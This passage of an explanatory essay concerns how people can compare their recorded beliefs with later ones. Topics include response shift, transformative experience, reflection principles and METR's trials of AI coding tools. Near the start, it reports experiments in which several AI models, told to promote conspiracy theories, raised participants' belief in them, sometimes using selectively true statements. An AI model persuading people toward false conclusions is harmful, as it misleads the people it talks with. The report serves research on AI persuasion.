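The balance changed when Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered confidence by 11.0 points, but arguing for one raised it by only 4.6, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. The remaining rise shows that a set of mostly true statements can still mislead if someone selects them to support a false conclusion.

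Among the most recent models in the experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, most of the change in belief was probably towards the truth. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 of them true. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. Costello and colleagues found no significant fall in belief among these people, and their result differed significantly from everyone else's. The group was too small for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with the conversations helping people tell true theories from false ones rather than making them doubt everything.

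### What one person can borrow

A person checking her own beliefs can't compare the same year with and without the experience, but she can copy parts of these experiments. The easiest part to copy is a control question, meaning one that the experience should not affect. When the teacher writes 30% on her card for phone bans, she could also record her credence that school uniforms raise exam results, which might be 30% too.

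If her July forecasts are 46% for phone bans and 31% for uniforms, something to do with phones probably changed her mind. If her uniforms forecast is 43%, she may have become more optimistic about school rules in general, or more willing to give high percentages. She should then attribute only a small part of the 16-point rise on phone bans to her experience of the ban. The comparison is easier if both forecasts start at similar probabilities, because a rise from 90% to 95% changes the odds much more than a rise from 30% to 35%.

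If a control question is too close to the subject, the experience may affect the answer to it as well. Arguing people out of one conspiracy theory also weakened their belief in others, and Hajj pilgrims became more likely to regard people of other religions as equals, even though non-Muslims cannot attend. If the question is too remote, it won't pick up the influences the teacher wants to rule out. Her credence that it will rain on her birthday, for example, would not reveal a growing enthusiasm for school discipline. It is safer to use two or three questions at different distances from the subject.

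At least one of the forecasts should be about a question with a known answer. Someone about to spend a month reading sceptical books on medicine could record her credence in a treatment that she has excellent reason to think works, along with her credence in more doubtful ones. If her credence in all of them falls by the same amount, the books have probably made her more suspicious but no better at telling which treatments work.

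The teacher could instead find a matched acquaintance who won't have the experience, such as a colleague who is staying at the old school, teaches the same subject and also starts near 30%. They would both write down their credences in September and again in July, without discussing phone bans in between. If the teacher went from 30% to 46% and her colleague from 30% to 40%, the new school could account for about 6 of the teacher's 16 points.

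One acquaintance is a very small control group, though. If each woman's answer tends to change by about 10 points over a year for no particular reason, the gap between them will typically change by about 14, so a 6-point difference would mean little. The teacher also chose her new school, perhaps because she was already changing her mind. She should pick the colleague in September, because in July she would be tempted to pick one whose answer suited her. Three or four colleagues would be better than one, and if their answers had all risen by about 16 points, she would have good reason to doubt that the new school had changed her mind.

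## Training courses and transformative experiences: when the question changes its meaning

A recorded probability is a fair starting point only if the question still means the same thing when the person answers it again. Someone who takes a course in listening may learn that good listening involves more than she thought, and decide that her confident answer on the first day was wrong. Her recorded answer is then misleading, and her later judgment of where she started may be more accurate.

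Psychologists call it a response shift when a person comes to understand a question or a scale differently, so that the same answer means something different before and after. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because if a course changes how people understand a scale, those who took it answer the final questionnaire by a new standard while the control group still uses the old one.

### The course that seemed to make people more dogmatic

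George Howard and colleagues (1979) came across response shift while evaluating an Air Force course in communication skills. The course was supposed to reduce dogmatism, but participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after it than before. In interviews, they explained that the course had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) describes this study and the four that followed.

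Howard and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two groups. One group rated themselves before and after the course. The other group answered only afterwards, rating both their present selves and their selves before the course. This rating of the past self is called a retrospective pretest, or "then-test". The first group reported no change on average, while 71% of the second group reported becoming less dogmatic. The groups' ratings of their present selves did not differ significantly, so the results differed because of how the groups rated their starting points.

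The retrospective ratings matched participants' written comments about the course, but people who wrongly believed they had improved would also have written favourable comments. The researchers therefore next studied skills that other people could measure.

In one study, Howard and colleagues selected women who scored as "highly feminine" on a questionnaire about sex roles, and randomly assigned them to a control group or to groups that practised skills stereotyped as masculine. The women responded aloud to eight taped situations before and after the training, and the researchers coded their responses. The women also rated themselves on assertiveness and other measures. The trained women differed significantly from the control group in 4 of 12 analyses when the researchers used recorded starting points, and in 8 when they used retrospective ones. Changes measured from the retrospective starting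 points also correlated more closely with changes in the coded responses, although the researchers advised caution about these correlations because change scores can be unreliable.

Another study followed students through a semester-long course in helping skills. The students interviewed volunteer clients for half an hour before and after the course, and judges who rated the interviews found a significant improvement. The comparison with retrospective ratings also showed a significant improvement, but the comparison with ratings recorded before the course showed no overall effect.

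The researchers then asked the same students to recall their original ratings. On average, the students' recollections were almost identical to the recorded ratings, though they had just rated their earlier skills differently in the retrospective pretest. Most knew that their original and retrospective ratings differed, and many explained why they thought the original ones were wrong.

This is the best evidence against treating a recorded prior as someone's true starting point. The helping-skills students could reproduce their old answers but no longer agreed with them, whereas the people in the Nixon and pandemic studies tried to reproduce theirs and got them wrong.

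### An example in numbers

Suppose a trainee rates her listening at 6 out of 10 both before and after a course. After the course, she also rates how well she listened before it, and gives herself a 3.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the recorded rating | 6 − 6 | 0 |
| Change from the retrospective rating | 6 − 3 | 3 |
| Response shift (recorded minus retrospective) | 6 − 3 | 3 |

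Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, set out the assumptions behind this arithmetic. The trainee must remember accurately how well she used to listen, and she must judge her past and present selves by the same standard. They also describe several ways a question's meaning can change. The trainee may change her standard for a 6, give some parts of listening more weight than before, or come to think of listening as a different kind of skill.

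Credences are less exposed to a change of standard, because 30% has a fixed meaning and "6 out of 10 for listening" doesn't. But the claim can still change. When the teacher wrote her card about phone bans, she may have imagined schools locking phones away all day. By July she may have learned that at most schools with a "ban", pupils just keep their phones in their bags. Suppose these would have been her credences if she had considered both versions each time:

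| | Phones locked away | Phones in bags |
|---|---|---|
| September | 30% | 10% |
| July | 46% | 20% |

If she answers in September about locked phones and in July about phones in bags, she will record credences of 30% and then 20%. She will conclude that she has become more sceptical of bans, although her credence in each version has risen.

### An improvement that existed only in memory

Another possible explanation for the trainee's three ratings is that she didn't improve and now underrates how good she used to be. *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (Michael Conway and Michael Ross, 1984) reports this kind of error. Conway and Ross randomly assigned students who wanted to join a study-skills programme to the programme or to a waiting list. All the students rated their skills beforehand, and after the programme the researchers asked them to recall those ratings.

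Students who had taken the programme remembered their earlier ratings as lower than they had been, while students on the waiting list made no systematic error. Those who took the programme also expected better grades, but their grades did not improve.

Conway and Ross attribute this to people's expectation that a course will help. If a student's skills seem no better than she remembers, she can keep that expectation by deciding they used to be worse. Ross later made this explanation part of his broader theory of recall.

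A control group can't settle which explanation is right, because in both the assertiveness study and the study-skills study, only the trained participants revised their view of the past. Independent measures are more useful. The judges saw the helping-skills students improve, which supports those students' low retrospective ratings, but the study-skills students' grades didn't support theirs. Grades are an imperfect measure of study skills, though, and some students may have learned to study better without getting higher marks that term.

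The students' accurate memories in the helping-skills study aren't decisive either. Someone can remember choosing a 6 and still rate her past self lower, to justify a semester's work or to be kind to her teachers. *The retrospective pretest: an imperfect but useful tool* calls the second motive the "learning effect", in which participants report having learned something, whether or not they did, so that the people running a workshop look good.

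### When each explanation applies

Later research supports both explanations, and the shift varies in size and even direction. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, medical students rated their earlier performance slightly lower in retrospect than they had at the time, with an effect size below 0.2. Using the retrospective ratings changed the estimated gain by only 3.3% on average. Students who gave their "then" and "now" ratings side by side reported slightly more improvement even than that, perhaps because those who thought they had learned a lot exaggerated the difference.

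*Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* found a shift in the opposite direction. The 335 participants' recorded and retrospective ratings differed significantly in 23 of 35 areas, and in 22 of those the students rated their starting level higher in retrospect than they had at the time. This made their improvement look smaller, so a wish to see improvement can't explain the shift. The students may have underrated themselves at first because they didn't know what the courses would demand.

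Hospital studies differ on whether response shift or faulty recall matters more. *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients* attributes the difference between recorded and retrospective change more to response shift than to faulty recall, and reports larger response shifts in severely injured people. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* reports that faulty recall may account for much of the difference among older patients.

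In practice, a response shift is hard to separate from a memory error. Researchers used to check people's memories by asking them to recall their original answers, as Howard and colleagues did. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023) question this check in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, because someone who has adopted a new standard may no longer be able to recall an answer she gave under the old one. A response shift could therefore cause the memory error that seems to rule it out. They conclude that researchers cannot unequivocally attribute the results of any existing quantitative method to a change in meaning.

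A study of knee surgery, *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, reaches a similar conclusion. To allow for inaccurate recall, it treated only shifts of at least 10 points, a tenth of the scale, as meaningful. This threshold filters out small recall errors, but larger ones can still be counted as meaningful shifts.

The most useful extra evidence is a person's own explanation of the change. Sprangers and colleagues suggest showing people their earlier answers and asking open questions about any differences. If the trainee says she used to think listening meant staying quiet, but the course taught her to check whether she had understood, she has identified a change in meaning. If she says only that she must have been worse before because the course was so good, she is probably inferring her earlier ability from her expectations of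 the course. Response shift is also more plausible when the course covers a skill that beginners rarely understand, and when an independent measure has risen by a comparable amount.

Even an independent measure may not settle whether response shift explains a result. In *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training*, novices improved on objective tests but not in their own ratings, as response shift would predict. However, the people they had helped didn't rate them as more skilful either, so a change in how the novices judged themselves may be only part of the explanation.

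### Experiences that people can't assess in advance

A trainee might have answered better on the first day if someone had explained the scale to her. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that no explanation can fully prepare people for some experiences. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, such as what it is like to see colour for the first time, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. She argues that becoming a parent can be both.

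One of Paul's examples is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have accepted and say they love their new lives, but they add that you can't understand what it's like until you try it. In standard decision theory, you would weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest average. Paul objects that you can't work out how good life as a vampire would be for you, because you can't imagine it. Your friends' enthusiasm is also hard to use, since they are judging with the preferences of vampires. She suggests that people facing such choices instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

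Richard Pettigrew and others have replied that people can be uncertain about values just as they are about facts. A woman who doesn't know what parenthood would be like for her can assign probabilities to finding it wonderful, tolerable or miserable, based on what other parents report. Paul responds that this lets statistics about other people replace her own perspective on how she wants to live.

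Pettigrew's reply seems enough for someone who only wants to record a credence. A prospective mother can write down an 80% chance that she will be glad to have had a child, based on what parents like her have said. Her credence afterwards will be harder to interpret. If it is 99%, she may have learned that parenthood suits the person she was, or she may have become someone with different standards for a good life. Paul's argument has much less force for a public claim, such as that phone bans raise exam results, because the truth of the claim doesn't depend on what the teacher comes to value.

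Medical researchers have encountered a milder form of the problem. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* reports that, during the development of a questionnaire for users of complementary medicine, people were surprised at how they felt. One said, "I never knew that I could feel like this". The researchers chose a retrospective pretest for this reason, since someone who hasn't imagined a state can't allow for it when deciding what the top of a scale means.

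### Comparing credences after thinking of something new

People also think of new possibilities when they learn about public questions. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the person already had in mind. Philosophers and economists who study "growing awareness" ask what should happen to the old credences.

Suppose the teacher's new school gets unusually good exam results. In September she thinks there is a 30% chance that the main reason is the phone ban, a 50% chance that it is better teaching and a 20% chance that it is a stronger intake of pupils. In November it occurs to her for the first time that the school might be removing weak pupils before the exams. She gives this explanation 20%, so the other three share the remaining 80%.

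The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed that in such cases the old possibilities should keep the same probabilities relative to one another, a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. The teacher's credences would become 24%, 40% and 16%, which are still in the ratio 3:5:2. Her credence in the phone ban has fallen from 30% to 24%, but she hasn't learned anything that favours better teaching or a stronger intake over the ban. She can check this by dividing 24 by 80, the new total for her original explanations, which gives 30% again.

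Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), object that the ratios shouldn't always stay fixed, because a new possibility may bear on the old ones. If the teacher thinks a school that removes weak pupils would probably also select strong ones at the start, her credence in a stronger intake should rise relative to the other two. She may therefore change the ratios, but she should be able to give a reason for it.

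She could have prepared for this in September by reserving perhaps 10% for "something I haven't thought of". That would remind her in July that the probability for a new explanation can come from this reserve as well as from the explanations she had listed.

### When to defer to a future self

If a course or an experience will improve someone's understanding, she might wonder whether to adopt her future opinion now. Under van Fraassen's reflection principle, she should treat her future self as an expert, so that her credence today equals the credence she expects to have on average. Unlike the martingale property, the principle applies even if she won't revise by Bayes' rule.

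David Christensen's counterexample to the reflection principle is an imaginary drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it can predict her future credence exactly, so the principle implies that she should already be 99% confident that she can fly. That is absurd, because taking the drug is no evidence that she can.

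Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument called a Dutch book. Suppose that before taking the drug, the woman is 1% confident that she can fly. She considers 1 cent a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if she can, so she sells one to a friend. Once the drug takes effect, she thinks the ticket is worth 99 cents and buys it back. She has lost 98 cents whether or not she can fly. Similar bets can guarantee a loss for anyone who violates the principle, which seems to show that something is wrong with her beliefs.

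Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that the bets reveal self-doubt, not incoherence. The woman's present beliefs are consistent, and they include the correct belief that she will soon be unreasonable. Briggs therefore limits the principle to people who are certain that everything they learn will be true and that they will revise their credences on it by Bayes' rule.

Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs also gives a version for people who expect to make mistakes:

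credence today, given a future credence of *r* = *r* − *D*

Here *D* is how far, on average, the person expects *r* to exceed what her evidence will support. If she expects *r* to be too low, *D* is negative. In the LSQ case, *D* equals the difference between 99% and her present credence, so learning what she will believe shouldn't change that credence.

In a less extreme example, a magician named Persi tells you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is eloquent enough to convince you completely even if he is guessing. Given that he will convince you it landed heads, your credence in heads today should be 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 10% for a lucky guess, so your future certainty will be 5 percentage points too high.

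The teacher can apply this formula to the enthusiastic staff room. Suppose she thinks that if her credence reaches 60% by July, there is an even chance that good evidence will have raised it. Otherwise her colleagues will have talked her into it, and her evidence will support only 30%. On average, 60% would then be 15 points too high, so in September her credence conditional on reaching 60% by July should be 45%.

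Briggs gives an example similar to a training course. An agnostic is considering a PhD at an imaginary university whose professors think people may choose what to believe, and she expects to come to believe in God if she goes. If she thinks the university would corrupt her judgment, she shouldn't defer to her future belief. If she thinks it would make her sensitive to a kind of evidence she has been missing, she should. If she expects some of each, she can defer partly.

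Deferring can be uncomfortable even when the process is sound. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small university who thinks she has made a major discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reason. She may want to stand by hers until the contrary evidence arrives, but Briggs argues that if she expects accurate evidence that isn't misleading, she should lower her credence now.

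This refinement doesn't fully cover transformative experiences. Briggs assumes the person already has credences conditional on each thing she might learn. Someone who can't conceive of what an experience will teach her lacks these credences, so she can only estimate *D* roughly, perhaps from how well other people's judgments have held up after the same experience.

### Whether beliefs at different times have to agree

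Some philosophers doubt that a gap between prior and posterior is ever a fault. Christensen, as Briggs describes his view, compares a person who believes something and later believes its opposite to two people who disagree, since neither case involves an inconsistent set of beliefs. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have developed this idea into what they call time-slice rationality, the view that whether someone's beliefs are rational at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time.

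Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) gives two main reasons against rules that link a person's beliefs over time. First, what a person should believe ought to depend on what is available from her own perspective, which doesn't include past opinions she has forgotten. Second, such rules depend on who counts as the same person. If someone could split into two people, each with her memories, philosophers would have to settle whether either was still her before the rules could apply. Hedden thinks the right response to evidence shouldn't depend on settling that question.

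On this view, the teacher does nothing wrong merely by moving from 30% to 60%, but her 60% may still be a poor fit for the evidence she has in July. Her card is useful for checking this, much like a note from a well-informed colleague who reached a different figure. If she has gained little evidence since September, at least one of the two credences was probably a poor fit for the evidence she had at the time.

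Briggs rejects the comparison with strangers because people reason in stages and make plans, which they couldn't do if their earlier and later selves had no more reason to agree than strangers do. Briggs wants a rule that prevents changes that look senseless from the person's own earlier perspective but still lets her learn, and thinks Bayes' rule does both.

The disagreement matters most when the teacher has forgotten why she wrote 30%. For Briggs, her September credences still determine how she should have responded to the exam results. Hedden and Moss would ask only whether her July credence fits the evidence she has in July. If she has kept a note of her reasons, they are part of that evidence too, and the two views will usually lead to similar advice.

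### Recording a prior that can be compared later

A concretely worded question is less likely to change its meaning. Nakonezny and Rodgers, in *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, report that scales with explicitly worded points and questions about people's knowledge both helped to reduce response shift. Instead of "phone bans raise exam results", the teacher could write, "If a typical secondary school locks pupils' phones away all day, its average exam grades two years later will be higher than if it hadn't."

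For a transformative experience, it helps to predict something observable. Someone who can't imagine life in a monastery can still record the probability that she will choose to stay after the first year. She may stay for reasons she can't yet understand, but anyone will be able to tell whether she stayed.

The teacher should also write a few lines on her reasons and what she takes the main terms to mean. If her note reads "pupils will sneak their phones out anyway", she will know in July that she was thinking about enforcement, not about whether phones distract people. The note also replaces part of the interview that Sprangers and colleagues recommend, because she can use it to identify what has changed without relying on memory.

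Finally, she can add a retrospective rating to the recorded one. Howard and colleagues proposed the retrospective pretest as an addition to the ordinary one, but some later evaluators have used it as a replacement, according to *Retrospective Pretest*. For beliefs, replacing the recorded prior would discard the only answer that later opinions can't alter.

The teacher could put the claim and its definitions on the front of the card and her credence and reasons on the back. In July, after writing down what she remembers answering, she reads only the front and answers three questions:

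- How likely is the claim, exactly as I worded it then?
- How likely is the claim as I would word it now?
- How likely would I have thought the new version in September?

With the figures used earlier, she would answer 46%, 20% and 10%, then turn the card over and find 30%. The rise from 30% to 46% is her most reliable comparison, because both probabilities are for the same wording and neither depends on memory. The rise from 10% to 20% concerns the question she now cares about, but it deserves less weight because she reconstructed the 10% afterwards. If she can no longer tell what she meant by the original wording, she shouldn't subtract one number from the other.

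## Software developers and AI tools: beliefs compared with a measured result

Recording a prior and a posterior for exactly the same question shows how far a belief moved, but not whether it moved towards the truth. Nobody can tell the teacher whether her belief about phone bans became more accurate. People also disagree about whether AI tools speed up programming, but researchers can measure the effect for particular developers, tools and tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measured this effect in early 2025 and also asked the developers what they believed before and after.

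### The trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task.

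The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI tools, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Their forecasts implied that AI would cut completion time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The table applies these figures to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

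| | Effect of AI on completion time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Belief after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers were estimating an amount, not stating a credence in a claim, but the same comparisons are possible.

### What the comparisons show

After weeks of using the tools, the developers lowered their optimistic estimate by only 4 percentage points, which reduced its distance from the measured result from 43 points to 39. They still believed the tools had sped them up, when the measured result was a slowdown. Someone who had only their forecast and their later belief would probably approve of the revision, since the developers had become slightly less optimistic with experience.

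Even those 4 points may not reflect a change of mind, because someone with the same belief could easily answer two different questions slightly differently. Becker and colleagues calculated the 24% from the developers' separate forecasts for each task. The 20% came from one exit-survey question, in which developers entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow.

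The exit interview outline also included a question about what effect developers had expected from AI before the study, so METR could compare the expectations they remembered with the ones they had recorded.

Experts were also too optimistic about AI's effect. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. None of the machine learning experts predicted a slowdown. Earlier experiments had found large gains from AI on simpler programming tasks, so the developers had good reasons to expect a speedup.

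The interval runs from almost no slowdown to a large one. The data could fit a true average slowdown of 5% but would be very hard to reconcile with a true average time saving of 20%. The developers reported their own working times, but screen recordings suggest that this did not cause the result. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' reports.

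The developers' mistake probably also contributed to the slowdown. They were free to ignore the AI tools on any task, so they could have stopped using them if they had known when the tools were slowing them down. Becker and colleagues list this overoptimism among five likely causes of the slowdown. The others include the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the AI's unreliable code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

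### How little a developer could learn from her own tasks

No developer saw how long the same task would take both with and without AI, so they may not have ignored the evidence they had. A developer who finished a task in two hours with AI had to compare that with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI.

Completion times also vary a lot, even after allowing for how hard the developer expected each task to be. The trial's confidence interval and task counts imply that about a third of tasks that typically take 100 minutes will take less than 54 minutes or more than 185. Suppose a developer is trying to tell whether AI makes her tasks 20% shorter or 19% longer. She uses AI on a task she would normally expect to take 100 minutes, and it takes 119. That result is only about 1.2 times as probable if AI slows her down as if it speeds her up.

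She learns more from all her tasks together, but still not much. The average developer in the trial completed about 15. Say she does eight with AI and seven without, keeps accurate times, and finds that the AI tasks took 19% longer after allowing for difficulty. On the logarithmic scale that METR used, the two possibilities are 0.40 apart and the standard error of her result is about 0.32. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio in favour of the slowdown is:

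exp((0.40 / 0.32)² / 2) ≈ 2.2

If she was initially 90% confident that AI was speeding her up, her odds were 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, dividing by 2.2 gives about 4 to 1, so she should still be 80% confident that AI was speeding her up, which was false for the average developer in the trial. Her estimate of the time saved, averaged over the two possibilities, would fall from about 16% to about 12%, close to the 4-point revision the developers made.

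METR could be much more confident than any developer could be from her own work, because it pooled everyone's tasks. If 16 developers each have independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.2, their combined likelihood ratio is about 300,000.

The same variation makes it hard to say which developers AI slowed down. METR's individual estimates showed a slowdown for 75% of them. But each developer did so few tasks that, even if AI had slowed every one of them by exactly 19%, roughly 30% would have looked faster with it by chance. The 25% who seemed to benefit may therefore have been slowed down too.

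A developer's general impression of her speed could be worse evidence than her timings. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Work that feels easier may also feel faster. If a developer would feel faster 90% of the time when AI sped her up and 80% of the time when it slowed her down, that feeling would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.125.

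The developers had some sense of which tasks suited AI. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the one-third of tasks with the largest forecast savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. Developers can compare AI-assisted tasks with each other from experience, which may be why they ranked the tasks fairly well but misjudged the overall effect.

So the small revision was reasonable, given what each developer could see. Being very sure of the 20% would have been unreasonable, but METR asked for a single figure, not a range, so nobody knows how sure they were. A developer who records an estimate like this can show how sure she is by adding a range, or her probability that AI is saving her any time at all.

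She could also run the experiment on herself, because programming tasks come up every day, unlike a pilgrimage or a year at a new school. She would write down how long she expects each task to take, then toss a coin to decide whether to use AI. If her results varied as much as those in METR's trial, she would need about 60 tasks to reach a typical likelihood ratio of 20 between the two possibilities in the example.

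### People can underestimate the benefit too

People don't always overestimate AI's help, so they can't correct their estimates simply by subtracting about 40 points. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, developers finished a standard task 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, attributes the two trials' different results to the complexity of the work. In the Copilot trial, everyone built the same simple web server from scratch, while METR's developers worked on large projects with many unwritten conventions.

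Beliefs can also be unrelated to the measured effect. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians using AI scribes, which listen to appointments and draft the notes. The 86.5% who thought they were spending less time on documentation were no more likely than the others to have measurably saved time.

The review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found that, across studies of coding assistants, developers' perceptions still tend to be more favourable than objective measurements. Part of the difference may arise because the perceptions and the measurements concern different things. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records from 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents made coding more productive, but that firms' software output did not rise as much. When developers used agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, colleagues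 took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. A developer at one of these firms could be right that she was coding faster but wrong to infer that her team was delivering that much more.

### The slowdown is now history

The 2025 trial is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge the effect of a tool they use every day. It provides little evidence about current AI tools, which are far more capable than the ones those developers used. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer considered this design reliable.

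METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. But METR thinks that developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the trial probably understated the gain.

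The main reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

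Suppose AI shortens half of a developer's tasks by 10% and the other half by 60%, and that all of them would take equally long without it. The average saving is 35%. If she withholds half of the 60% tasks from the trial, it will measure a saving of about 27%. Developers' beliefs about AI therefore affected the measurement that METR needed to check those beliefs. The selection would hide a real gain only if developers were right about which tasks AI helped with, but the 2025 trial suggests they were fairly good at that.

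Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR (2026) instead analyzed transcripts of its own staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, using a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that the seven people studied had completed the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. Several staff also estimated their own time savings, and all of their figures were lower than those from the transcripts. METR treats the transcript figures as a rough upper limit, because the model tended to overestimate how long people would have taken and staff used AI for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The gap therefore doesn't show that staff underestimated how much time AI saved them.

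In a newer experiment, nobody had to work without AI. Participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. However, the experiment measured the benefit of a newer model over an older one, so it doesn't show whether developers are right about the benefit of AI as a whole.

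#### Which way the minus sign points

METR reports changes in completion time, so −18% means tasks took 18% less time. Other accounts use the minus sign for lost productivity. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) lists METR's 2025 slowdown as −19%, beside a gain of +26.1% from another study. A reader who compared that −19% with METR's later −18% would think almost nothing had changed, although the first estimate is a slowdown and the second is a speedup.

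According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), posts also circulated saying that METR's new figure showed an 18% productivity boost, although METR had said that its data were too compromised to be reliable. The conversion was slightly wrong too, since finishing in 18% less time means working about 22% faster.

Anyone recording a belief of this kind should write it out in words, such as "I think my tasks take 20% less time with AI than without it", because a bare "−20%" could be misread a year later, even by the person who wrote it.

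### What people now say about 2025

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked mainly how much AI had increased the value of their work, because gains in speed can overstate gains in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but gain little if she barely needed it. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while the medians for the three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

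One of the value questions covered three dates. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The first was a recollection and the last was a forecast.

Respondents can forecast a rise without violating the martingale property, because they expect the tools to improve. The property applies to their forecast for 2027, which they should not expect to go up or down on average as the date approaches.

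The 1.3 is harder to interpret because it can't substitute for an answer recorded in 2025. Respondents estimated how much AI had helped them in March 2025, not how much they had thought it was helping at the time. Someone who was enthusiastic in 2025 but has since decided that AI was wasting her time should give a number below 1, even if she remembers her enthusiasm perfectly.

Respondents could also remember figures that are too close to their present ones, or too far from them if they assume that the older tools helped much less.

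METR notes that the 1.3 is broadly consistent with how much developers in its 2025 trial thought AI was helping. They forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, which is equivalent to working 1.32 times as fast. The measured result was equivalent to working 0.84 times as fast, so the 1.3 agrees only with what they believed. Even that agreement is weak evidence, because the survey covered different people doing more varied work and asked about value instead of speed.

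METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that they had learned from its earlier findings and lowered their estimates towards the truth, but says they may have overcorrected or may do different work. In a review of a risk report from Anthropic, METR (2026) cited the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions as one reason it learned little about the overall level of risk from a survey on model use.

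The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR hopes to survey the same people again. If it does so in March 2027, it will already have their recorded answers for 2026 and forecasts for 2027. It could then ask them both to recall their 2026 answers and to judge again how much AI was helping them then, as Howard and colleagues did with the helping-skills students.

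METR could also compare each person's forecast with what they report in 2027. If a woman who forecast 2.5 reports 2.5, she will have predicted her own later opinion correctly, but the developers in the 2025 trial came close to doing that too. To find out whether she is right about AI's effect on her work, METR would have to measure that effect as well as ask her about it. As far as METR knows, its 2025 trial is still the only study to have done both with the same people and the same measure.

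## Experts who said in advance what would change their minds

METR could check the developers' beliefs by timing their work. On most contested questions no such check is possible, so people have to weigh whatever evidence turns up. Two people can read the same evidence, end up disagreeing more than before, and each claim to have weighed it fairly. Their credences before and after don't show which of them, if either, is wrong.

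### One set of evidence, two directions

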